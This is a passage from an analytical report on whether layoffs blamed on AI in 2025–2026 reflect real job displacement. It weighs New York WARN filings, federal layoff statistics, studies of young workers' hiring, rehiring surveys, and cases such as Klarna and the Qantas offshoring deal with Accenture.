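The Resume.org poll, in which 59% of hiring managers said they stressed AI because it is received better, is probably the least reliable of these sources. The answer combines a practice with a motive, so a manager who stresses AI because it is the true reason has no obvious way to say so. Resume.org also benefits from press coverage of its polls. The result is poor evidence of how many layoffs were falsely explained.

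### New York's automation box

New York requires employers to file a Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) notice before large layoffs, usually 90 days in advance. The rule covers layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees within 30 days, and of 25 or more if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

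By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 employees. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that none of the employers listed AI. In May National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reported the same result for the first full year after the change. Giella repeated it in December, but for the same year, so the published counts don't cover the summer and autumn of 2026. They may hardly cover the spring, since the May article still puts the number of employers at "more than 160". Block announced its large cut in late February and Atlassian followed in March, so most of the layoffs at the centre of the dispute probably came too late to be included.

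Critics see the empty boxes as proof that companies tell investors one thing and the government another, but to show that, they would need a company that publicly blamed AI for a layoff and then left the box blank for the same layoff. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) gives Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as examples, but reports only that they had discussed adopting AI tools, not that they had blamed AI for job losses. Amazon had publicly attributed its cuts to layers and bureaucracy, so its blank box was consistent with its public explanation.

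A little arithmetic helps to judge how surprising the zero is. If the affected employees in New York had lost their jobs to AI as often as Challenger's figures for 2025 imply, between 4.7% and 6.2% of them, or roughly 1,300 to 1,800 people, would have appeared under a ticked box. But employers tick boxes, and employees don't. If each employer has a chance *q* of ticking the box, independently of the others, the chance that none of 162 does so is

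(1 − *q*)¹⁶².

If *q* is 5%, the chance of a zero is only about 1 in 4,000. The chance rises to about 20% if *q* is 1%, so a zero would then be unremarkable. A figure of 1% of employers is plausible for 2025, because a few large companies seem to account for much of the AI total. The filings are good evidence that few employers in New York were willing to name automation, but they can't show that none had reason to.

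### Why an honest employer might leave the box blank

The Hunton lawyers offer several innocent explanations. New York changed its form without changing the law behind it, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The form doesn't define "technological innovation or automation", so an employer may doubt whether a coding assistant counts. It is also unclear whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoff or just one of several.

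The last ambiguity matters most, because nearly all the disputed layoffs had more than one reason. An employer that thinks it must pick the main reason will choose economic conditions whenever AI came second, while one that reads "contributed" literally should tick the AI box even for a small effect.

The question also fits displacement much better than the other ways AI can lead to job losses. A company that dismisses 300 people to pay for data centres has not automated anything, so it could leave the box blank and tell shareholders that the layoffs were part of a move to AI, and both statements would be true. The same goes for a company that cuts jobs because it expects its tools to be ready next year but has no technology to name yet. A company that shrinks its support staff by not replacing leavers never has to file a notice.

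Employers also have self-interested reasons not to tick the box. Ticking it gains them nothing and creates a public record that unions, politicians and the dismissed workers' lawyers can quote. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) predicted in January 2025 that employers' reluctance to admit to such cuts would be an obstacle. The filings are therefore not necessarily more accurate than the press releases, since executives have a motive to overstate AI's role to investors and employers have a motive to leave it out of state forms. The true number for New York could fall within a wide range, probably above zero but below what a reader of earnings calls would guess.

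Some states want employers to report more detail. In June New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their staff. They would have to give the number of employees displaced, hours reduced, jobs created and positions they chose not to refill because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The requirement takes effect in July 2027.

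The New York bill would cover unfilled vacancies, which both Challenger's count and the WARN notices miss, but it would not settle what counts as an effect of AI. George Borrello, a state senator who voted against it, asked on the Senate floor how anyone would know what to count. His example, in the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), was a business that uses ChatGPT for its advertising instead of hiring someone. The business would have to report a job that never existed, based on its own guess about whether it would otherwise have hired someone. Borrello objected mainly to the fine of $500 a day for companies that don't report, but his question about how to identify AI's effects is fair.

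## Whether employment data show workers being replaced

Economists estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't, and checking whether employment in the two groups has diverged since late 2022. They have to estimate the effect because nobody can observe how many jobs businesses would have created without ChatGPT. Unlike layoff announcements and state forms, this method doesn't depend on employers' explanations.

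One way to test whether AI is replacing workers is to compare employment across occupations with different levels of AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already used for. Customer service representatives have high exposure, and roofers have low exposure. If AI is replacing workers, employment should fall most in exposed occupations and at companies that have adopted AI. If companies are using AI as a pretext for layoffs, exposure should make little difference.

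Displacement predicts a fall in employment concentrated in jobs exposed to AI, but such a fall wouldn't prove displacement, because other causes could also produce it. Technology companies hired too many software engineers during the pandemic, and correcting for that would reduce employment in a highly exposed occupation. Layoffs made in anticipation of AI would also reduce employment in exposed jobs, even if the tools never worked. A company that only needs money for data centres would be expected to cut expensive staff, regardless of how much of their work AI can do.

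### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab takes the broadest view, tracking the share of all workers in each occupation since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. After 33 months, they found the labour market mostly stable.

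Rogelberg reported that early in 2026 the mix of occupations was still not changing fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and that people from highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed longer than before. The lab also compared AI with the arrival of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the change was somewhat sharper in the months after AI's launch than with the earlier technologies, but broadly similar. The sharper start is weak evidence of an AI effect because the pandemic hiring boom was ending in the same months.

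A common way to measure a change in the mix is the dissimilarity index,

*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ᵢ(now) − *s*ᵢ(then)|,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of workers in occupation *i*. If programmers fall from 3% of workers to 2%, nurses rise from 2% to 3% and nothing else changes, *D* is 1%. One worker in a hundred would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

American employers have nearly 160 million people on their payrolls. Even if they had carried out all the roughly 142,000 job cuts they attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, and everyone who lost a job had moved to a different occupation, the index would have risen by only 0.09 percentage points. Yale's result is good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it can't show whether Dorsey was right about the 4,000 people at Block.

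### AI-attributed cuts among all layoffs

Layoff statistics have the same limitation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 21,000 workplaces every month. Its figure for "layoffs and discharges" covers most kinds of involuntary job loss, including firings for cause and the end of seasonal work (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release*, 2026).

Monthly layoffs and discharges for January to October 2026 add up to about 17.2 million. The figures for January to March come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region*, those for April to July from FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), the August figure from a later Bureau of Labor Statistics table, and those for September and October from Carter (2026), in *Job Market*. Official figures for November are not out yet, so a fair comparison between this total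 and AI-attributed cuts leaves out the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts from that month.

| January to October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All US layoffs and discharges | about 17,165,000 |
| Cuts that employers attributed to AI | 121,401 |
| AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs | 0.7% |
| AI-attributed cuts in an average month | about 12,100 |

Even if AI caused every layoff blamed on it, it would explain about one layoff in 140. If November's layoffs match the average of the previous ten months, the share for the eleven months will be about 0.75%.

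This is far below the 21% in the headlines because that figure is a share of announced cuts only, which came to under 700,000 in eleven months, or about 4% of all layoffs. Most people who lose their jobs work for employers whose layoffs never make the news.

An extra 12,100 layoffs a month would be invisible in the national total. When the bureau compared March with April 2026, total layoffs had to change by at least 237,000 to count as statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*. That is nearly 20 times as many. Averaging over ten months helps, because random errors partly cancel out. If the errors were independent from month to month, the threshold would fall to about

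237,000 / √10 ≈ 75,000 a month,

which is still six times the AI figure. The bureau's revisions can also exceed the whole effect. In November it raised its estimate for August alone by 127,000, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) records. That is more than all the cuts employers attributed to AI in ten months.

The comparison is rough because the AI share includes some announced cuts that will happen years from now and leaves out any workers whom employers replaced with AI without saying so. But even if AI had caused five times as many layoffs as employers attributed to it, the total would be about 61,000 a month, below both thresholds.

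Total layoffs fell from 1.891 million in October 2025 to 1.567 million in October 2026, according to Carter. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes the layoff rate of 1% as near historic lows. Those figures rule out a wave of AI layoffs across the whole economy. They don't show that the technology companies were wrong about their own cuts, because those cuts were smaller than the drop of 324,000, and total layoffs could have fallen even if AI caused all of them.

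An effect of this size is easier to see in a single industry. The information industry, which includes software publishing, film, broadcasting and telecommunications, employs fewer than 3 million people in the United States. Its employers laid off 39,000 people, or 1.4%, in April 2025. In March and April 2026, around the time of the cuts at Block and Atlassian, they laid off about 60,000 a month, or just over 2%. The monthly rate fell back to 1.4% by July, then rose to 1.7% in September, compared with 1.3% a year earlier.

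Official data show that layoffs rose in part of the technology sector in the spring, but not why. A delayed correction for over-hiring would look the same in these data, and so would layoffs to pay for data centres.

### Jobs that companies never filled

A company can also shrink without laying anybody off. The change in its headcount equals

hires − quits − layoffs − other departures,

and AI may affect only the hires. Suppose a support department has 1,000 people and 150 of them leave every year. If AI tools mean that the department needs to replace only 50 of them, it will have 900 people after a year without a single layoff.

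Small changes in hiring can affect more people than the layoffs in dispute. American employers hired 5.365 million people in October 2026, according to Carter. If AI led them to leave 1% of those positions empty, nearly 54,000 fewer people would find work each month. Over ten months, that would be more than four times the number of job cuts attributed to AI. Layoffs wouldn't rise, and might fall, because a company that shrinks when people leave has less reason to dismiss anyone.

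Unemployment by occupation, one of the measures Yale uses, can also miss this. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so a survey can't count them as an unemployed programmer. To find such people, researchers have to look at who is starting work.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, looked at unemployment and job starts. Their measure, "observed exposure", combines what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated uses. This suits the layoff dispute better than a measure of theoretical ability alone, because AI can't have displaced workers by doing tasks that nobody yet gives it. But it misses work that people do with other companies' models.

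Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, as TechInformed reported. But workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, relative to the least exposed ones. They call this decline "barely statistically significant". It could also mean that young people were staying in their existing jobs or choosing other careers, or that the survey recorded job changes inaccurately. Anthropic corrected the paper three days after publication because a chart of job starts had swapped the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups.

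A much larger set of payroll records shows a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting size. It was at 89%, so the shortfall was

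1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%.

The shortfall by the same measure was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% for people aged 35 to 49.

The Anthropic and Stanford figures are closer than they look, although one measures people starting jobs and the other measures people in them. If hiring falls by 14% and people leave their jobs at the same rate as before, employment eventually falls by 14% too, and it does so fairly quickly in an age group that everyone ages out of within four years.

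The shortfall in young workers is small as a share of all workers but large compared with the layoffs attributed to AI. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and 57% of them were in the two groups most exposed to AI in 2022. In a workforce of 10,000 with the same make-up, the shortfall would be at most about 120 young workers. The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 amount to 9 for every 10,000 American employees. However, the shortfall in the Stanford sample built up over three and a half years, and AI may not have caused all of it.

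The most important result for the layoff dispute is that the gap came from reduced hiring. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, voluntarily or not. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the opposite of what displacement would imply. Their study therefore gives some support to the idea that AI reduces the number of jobs, but none to the claim that it let companies dismiss existing employees. The study can't refute that claim for particular companies, since a few large layoffs would hardly register in data on millions of workers.

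Over-hiring in technology also probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

The data on job openings are mixed. Irwin reported that in October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. That is evidence against a general collapse in demand for white-collar workers. But the rise in finance and insurance was 58% in one month, which suggests that at least some of it is noise, and the national hiring rate didn't change. In the information industry, openings fell from 157,000 in July 2025 to 96,000 a year later.

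### How much of the young workers' gap is due to AI

The main challenge to the Stanford study is that occupations exposed to AI tend to employ more graduates. Anything that made the job market worse for young graduates would therefore open a gap between exposed and unexposed occupations, even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Their main test uses firms they could follow from January 2018. Employment growth for young workers at these firms was 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for education reduced the difference to 9.1 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it reduced the difference from 19.3 points to 5.9.

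The control also made the estimates much less precise, because exposure and education are so closely correlated that few occupations in the comparison differ in one but not the other. The 9.1-point difference has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 20 points. The data are compatible both with no gap and with one as large as the original estimate.

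It isn't clear that researchers should control for education. Language models are good at using written, standardised knowledge, which is much of what people learn at college. If AI replaces young graduates for that reason, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a slump in graduate hiring wouldn't explain.

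Another reason for caution is that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline took them below it. They add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

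The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived throughout the period.

The study's researchers now lead with a gap that isn't adjusted for what was happening at each firm as a whole, a less noticed change that bears more directly on the layoffs. Earlier versions gave the adjusted gap, first as 13% and then as 16%. The adjustment compares exposed and unexposed workers at the same employer. Without it, if a company with mostly exposed staff shrank because it had overhired, its job cuts would wrongly count as an effect of exposure. The unadjusted gap needs fewer modelling choices. The researchers acknowledge that the adjusted estimates still show a gap in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

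The best evidence for an AI effect comes from a study that used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. The study estimated the effect of each kind of use while holding the other constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automated use. The effect shrank steadily with age. Working with AI was associated with rising employment among people over 40.

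High interest rates or a surplus of graduates would not naturally produce that pattern. AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young workers, but by less than 19%, because the gap is smaller after controlling for education and in the national surveys.

### Companies that adopt AI and companies that don't

Comparing employers should address the dispute more directly. If AI lets companies do the same work with fewer people, companies that adopt it should shrink relative to similar companies that don't. Several researchers have made such comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the approach promising but list several problems with it.

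Companies don't adopt AI at random. A fast-growing company may adopt it early because it has the money and the engineers, and then AI will seem to create jobs. A struggling company may adopt it as part of a cost-cutting plan, as critics say Block did, and then AI will seem to destroy jobs that the company would have cut anyway.

Adoption is also hard to measure. Two companies may both report using AI when one has bought a chatbot that few employees open and the other has rebuilt its support department around AI agents. A company that freezes hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year counts as a non-adopter, so its shrinking workforce makes employment at adopters look better by comparison.

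The most serious problem with comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't is that one company's AI can eliminate jobs at another. Chegg, for example, lost traffic to AI products. Comparing it with the companies that make those products would show the AI companies growing and Chegg shrinking, which might be taken as evidence that AI creates jobs. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale whenever an adopter lowers its prices and takes customers from its rivals.

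The results so far mostly concern hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two studies that found fewer people entering junior roles, one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and one by Tucker (2026). Tucker used US government records, so the evidence does not come only from ADP's customers.

A 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite, looked at layoffs themselves and found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California had higher layoff rates. That is closer to what Dorsey and Benioff described than anything in the payroll data, and many of the companies in the dispute are based in California. But the state's technology companies also did much of the over-hiring, so both sides would expect higher layoff rates among exposed graduates there.

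A better test would be to list the job titles lost in each layoff blamed on AI. If a company credited coding tools but cut mostly recruiters and salespeople, replacement by those tools would be a poor explanation. Replacement would be much more believable if the company cut support staff and its chatbot's share of resolved cases had risen by a similar amount.

### Call centres

Call centres come close to that kind of test because chatbots can already handle many of their conversations from start to finish. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

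A worldwide figure is more useful here than a national one because offshoring alone can't easily explain a global decline. When a company moves a call centre from Ohio to Manila, American employment falls but the world total stays about the same. Weaker demand or better self-service websites could still explain a global decline.

The 5.3% decline also understates the change if the industry would otherwise have kept growing. Assuming it would have grown by 2% a year, employment after almost three years was about 10% below the level it would have reached. The Stanford study uses the same reasoning.

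Even so, 10% is far below the 44% cut that Benioff said Salesforce had made to its support staff. Salesforce is unlikely to be typical, because it develops its own AI support agents and has unusually strong reasons to use them.

Contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest hubs, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). This growth is compatible with the global decline in jobs. The figure includes firms that do other office work, such as bookkeeping, and the country can gain jobs while the world loses them if companies in rich countries send it more of the calls that chatbots can't handle.

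## Whether the jobs come back, at lower pay or in other countries

Many critics suspect that companies cut jobs in the name of AI and then, without announcing it, refill them with cheaper staff or move them abroad. In such cases people still do the work, as when a company moves customer calls from a rich country to the Philippines. If the practice is common, AI replaced much less work than employers said.

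The claim that the jobs come back can mean that a company rehires the same people, hires new people at lower pay or moves the work abroad, and each of these needs different evidence. Suppose a company dismisses 100 support workers in Ohio and attributes the cuts to a chatbot. Over the next year it rehires 5 of them, hires 25 new people in Ohio at lower pay, and pays a contractor in Manila to supply another 40. It has rehired 5% of the people it dismissed, refilled 30% of the jobs at home and offshored 40% of them. The other 30 jobs are gone, perhaps because of the chatbot. The share of jobs that came back can be reported as anywhere from 5% to 70%, depending on which of these are counted, and people can choose the low figure to argue that AI worked or the high one to argue that it failed.

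### The forecasts

The best-known number in this debate comes from Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, which forecast in late 2025 that half of AI-attributed layoffs would be "quietly reversed, with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages". In the full report, quoted by ITPro, Forrester expected employers to hand over much of this work "under the guise of AI". It pointed to immature AI systems and cited a finding that 55% of employers who had cut staff in favour of automation regretted it, though employers who regret a layoff may not reverse it.

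By January Forrester's forecast was "over half". Some journalists have since reported it as having already happened. The headline of TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* also includes the claim that employers are "paying them less to come back", but the article bases this on Forrester's forecast.

In a February announcement about customer service, Gartner (2026) likewise predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Gartner's forecast is about companies and Forrester's is about layoffs, so one could easily be right and the other wrong. A company that cut 1,000 people and hired back 10 would count towards Gartner's half, though it had reversed only 1% of its cuts. In October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders, and only 20% had cut agents because of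 AI. If that share still holds, the forecast implies rehiring at about one in ten customer-service organisations.

An earlier forecast from the same firm is easy to confuse with this one, but it concerns companies cancelling planned cuts rather than rehiring workers after making them. Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that half of the organisations expecting to shrink their customer-service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027.

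Nobody seems to have checked either rehiring forecast against a proper count. At the end of October 2026, it was still unclear how common reversals were, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press story. One reason, according to Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, is that shareholders may have loved the original cut, so executives would rather not announce that they "shouldn't have done that".

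### What employers and workers report

The highest rehiring figures come from Careerminds, which sells outplacement (help for laid-off staff in finding work) and workforce-planning tools. In February 2026 it surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that 32.7% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had already refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half.

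These answers allow a rough estimate of the share of jobs that came back. Assume that the remaining 31.7% of organisations refilled less than a quarter of the roles, and give every organisation the same weight. The lowest possible average is

0.327 × 25% + 0.356 × 50% ≈ 26%,

and the highest is

0.317 × 25% + 0.327 × 50% + 0.356 × 100% ≈ 60%.

Forrester's estimate of half falls within that range, but the published results don't give the pay or location of the refilled jobs, so they can't support the rest of its forecast.

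Careerminds also presents its results carelessly. It claims in a heading that 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies cost more than they saved, but in the figures underneath, only 30.9% lost money and 42.4% broke even. Just under 79% of the respondents said their organisation had laid people off because of technology such as AI, but HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs* misreports this as 79% of recent layoffs having that cause.

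Other surveys of employers give much lower figures. In July the recruitment firm Robert Half found that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles (Hong 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). TechSpot reported an earlier Robert Half figure of 29%, with the highest rate, 44%, in finance. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, also found a rate of 32% among organisations that had cut jobs expecting savings from AI, according to HRTech Edge.

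Robert Half and Orgvue found that about a third of employers had rehired, while Careerminds found that at least two-thirds had. If the lower figure is right, Gartner's forecast is well short of coming true; if the higher one is, it came true in the month Gartner published it. The true share is more likely to be near a third, because two firms found that figure separately and Careerminds' write-up is loose. All three firms stand to gain if employers worry that they cut too deeply.

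SHL surveyed workers instead, in June and July, and its result is not believable as it stands. Of the American respondents, 19.1% said that their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) gives the American sample as 1,029 employed adults, so about 197 people said this. The same share of the nearly 160 million people on American payrolls would be about 30 million, well above the total of about 17 million layoffs for all reasons in the first ten months of 2026. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties, or a task that software took over for a while. The headline of Hong's article also wrongly describes the figure as nearly 20% of the workers whom AI replaced, when it is a share of everyone SHL asked.

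### What personnel records show

The only direct measurement among these figures comes from Visier, a company that analyses personnel data. It examined the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, on average after just under six months. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* also found that those who returned got a 5% pay rise, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed.

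That is evidence against the idea that employers rehire the same people at lower pay. It doesn't cover a new hire who takes over the job at a lower salary or a contractor's employee in another country. Neither appears in the records as a returning worker, so Visier's 5.3% and the much higher survey figures can both be right.

The rehiring records are mostly too old to show the effect of AI. They run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned to a former employer within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) mentions a recent increase, but Andrea Derler, the Visier researcher it quotes, was less certain than the headline and said it was hard to tell what was driving the increase.

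The older figures are useful as a baseline. For years before anyone blamed AI, companies rehired some of the workers they had laid off, because they had misjudged what they needed or because business picked up. To show that AI-attributed layoffs are unusually likely to fail, a researcher would have to compare them with ordinary layoffs at similar companies, and none of these surveys does that. Managers were 68% more likely than other employees to return, which should worry companies such as Amazon and Block that have been removing layers of management.

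### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, appears in almost every article about reversals. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reported that Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 people to 3,800 in a year and that Siemiatkowski wanted to get down to 2,000. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that the strategy had gone too far. He said the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality".

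Klarna's workforce had shrunk because the company did not replace people who left, so it had few dismissed employees to rehire. Careerminds's statement that Klarna then "started rehiring those roles" is therefore misleading. The new customer-service workers log in remotely "in an Uber-type of setup". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace a few thousand agents whom Klarna employed through outside contractors. A spokesperson told Hong that the company had directly hired only a "small number" of highly skilled people.

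Klarna also expected to keep shrinking. Ritchie, an editor at the technology site DevX, quotes Siemiatkowski as predicting that the company would go from 3,000 people to about 2,500 within a year. Siemiatkowski thought better AI might speed this up. Klarna's experience is good evidence that its chatbot handled some customers badly, but the company did not restore its old headcount. It also brought work back from contractors, which is close to the opposite of what critics accuse employers of doing.

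Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a small layoff. In July 2025 it announced that a voice bot on its phone lines had made 45 customer-service jobs unnecessary. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and conceded that its assessment had overlooked relevant considerations and that the roles were not redundant. It let the 45 people choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other roles at the bank or leave. The bank could have checked its call volumes before the announcement, so this looks more like carelessness than a plan to hire cheaper staff.

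Ford's case is not really a reversed layoff. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) explains that Ford hired, promoted or brought back 350 engineers over three years, many of them former employees. Many reports instead describe Ford as hiring all 350 in June 2026 because its AI quality checks had failed. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough. His admission about what AI could do without experienced engineers doesn't establish that Ford had dismissed those engineers to make way for AI.

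### Qantas and the Australian dispute

The accusation that AI is a cover for offshoring became a national argument in Australia in November 2026. On 10 November the airline Qantas announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that would affect around 850 corporate jobs, about 3% of its 28,000 Australian staff. Accenture would take over the work and do most of it in India. Finance, procurement, human resources and marketing would change first, by mid-2027. Qantas planned to transform these services through automation and AI "over time", according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026).

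The chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, put more weight on technology in an email to staff, saying that leading organisations were using AI to "completely transform how they work" and that standing still was not an option. The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026), which quotes the email, also describes an airline under financial pressure. Annual net profit had fallen by about a fifth to A$1.3 billion, although revenue had grown by 7.1%, and high fuel prices had reduced the result by A$420 million. If Qantas saves A$60,000 a year on each job, which is an assumption, cutting 850 jobs would save A$51 million a year, about an eighth of the amount lost to high fuel prices.

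The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected workers, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Unions more generally argued that lower-paid workers overseas, not AI, were replacing Australians. *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that Qantas did not respond to the charge of AI washing. A spokesperson said the company would keep consulting the unions and was focusing on moving people to other roles and supporting them.

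The union's second complaint concerned an earlier assurance about offshoring. In August, a newspaper reported that Qantas might outsource up to 1,000 jobs to India. Information Age reported then that the airline confirmed it was talking to Accenture but denied that it had decided anything. According to the union, Qantas also assured it that there was no plan to offshore any Australian jobs. In Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026), the union's Scott Cowen demanded to know what had changed.

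The Australian government did not endorse the charge of AI washing. Asked about the cuts, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called AI "an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", and a government spokesperson said employers should train workers to use it. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity and competition, was more critical on the radio a week later, saying he was "very disappointed" by the offshoring and reminding Qantas of the taxpayer support it had received during the pandemic (Leigh 2026, *Transcript*). But he thought companies in general were moving "largely" towards automation rather than offshoring. A government report in July had found no evidence of large job losses from AI in Australia.

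The unions are right about the first stage of the deal. Qantas itself says people in India will take over most of the work, so AI is not yet displacing the 850. Jose and Chen write that other large Australian companies have cut staff at home and expanded in India, the Philippines and Vietnam without explicitly mentioning AI. Three months before Qantas, the supermarket chain Coles made its own offshoring deal with Accenture, affecting several hundred corporate roles. Its spokesperson talked about "technology, digital and specialist capabilities", according to The New Daily's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal* (2026).

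"Launder" is too strong, though, because Qantas disclosed the move to India in the same announcement, which an employer trying to pass offshoring off as automation would presumably not have done. A fairer criticism is that Hudson's email gave AI too much prominence, since the savings would come first from cheaper labour.

### Whether AI makes offshoring easier

Uri Gal, the Sydney professor who had written about AI washing in March, asked Jose and Chen why Qantas first has to transfer the work to other people if AI is making the jobs redundant.

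Moving the work to a contractor could be a step towards automating it. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that organisations don't spend enough time working out how their work gets done. A contractor that takes over a finance department has to learn its procedures and write them down, and software needs the same information. Accenture can also spread the cost of building a tool over many clients. But Qantas would save money on wages even if the automation never came.

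The share of the savings that comes from AI depends on whether the company adopts AI or moves the job offshore first. Suppose a job costs A$100,000 a year in Australia and A$40,000 through a contractor in India, and AI can halve the labour it needs. Doing both saves the company A$80,000 a year. AI accounts for A$50,000 of that if it is adopted first, but only A$20,000 if the job moves first.

| Order | Saved by offshoring | Saved by AI |
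|---|---|---|
| Offshoring first, then AI | A$60,000 | A$20,000 |
| AI first, then offshoring | A$30,000 | A$50,000 |

Qantas chose to offshore first. With these invented figures, three-quarters of its saving would come from cheaper labour.

AI might also help cause the offshoring. It can translate, draft fluent English and find the right rule in a client's manual, so a less experienced worker abroad can take on tasks that a company used to keep close to headquarters. If a company moves jobs only because AI has made the remote team good enough, AI caused the loss of the Australian jobs, even though it didn't automate them and people still do the work. It would then be wrong to accuse the company of AI washing for blaming the layoffs on AI, unless it claimed that AI had automated the jobs.

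AI can push the other way too. Moving *n* jobs abroad pays when

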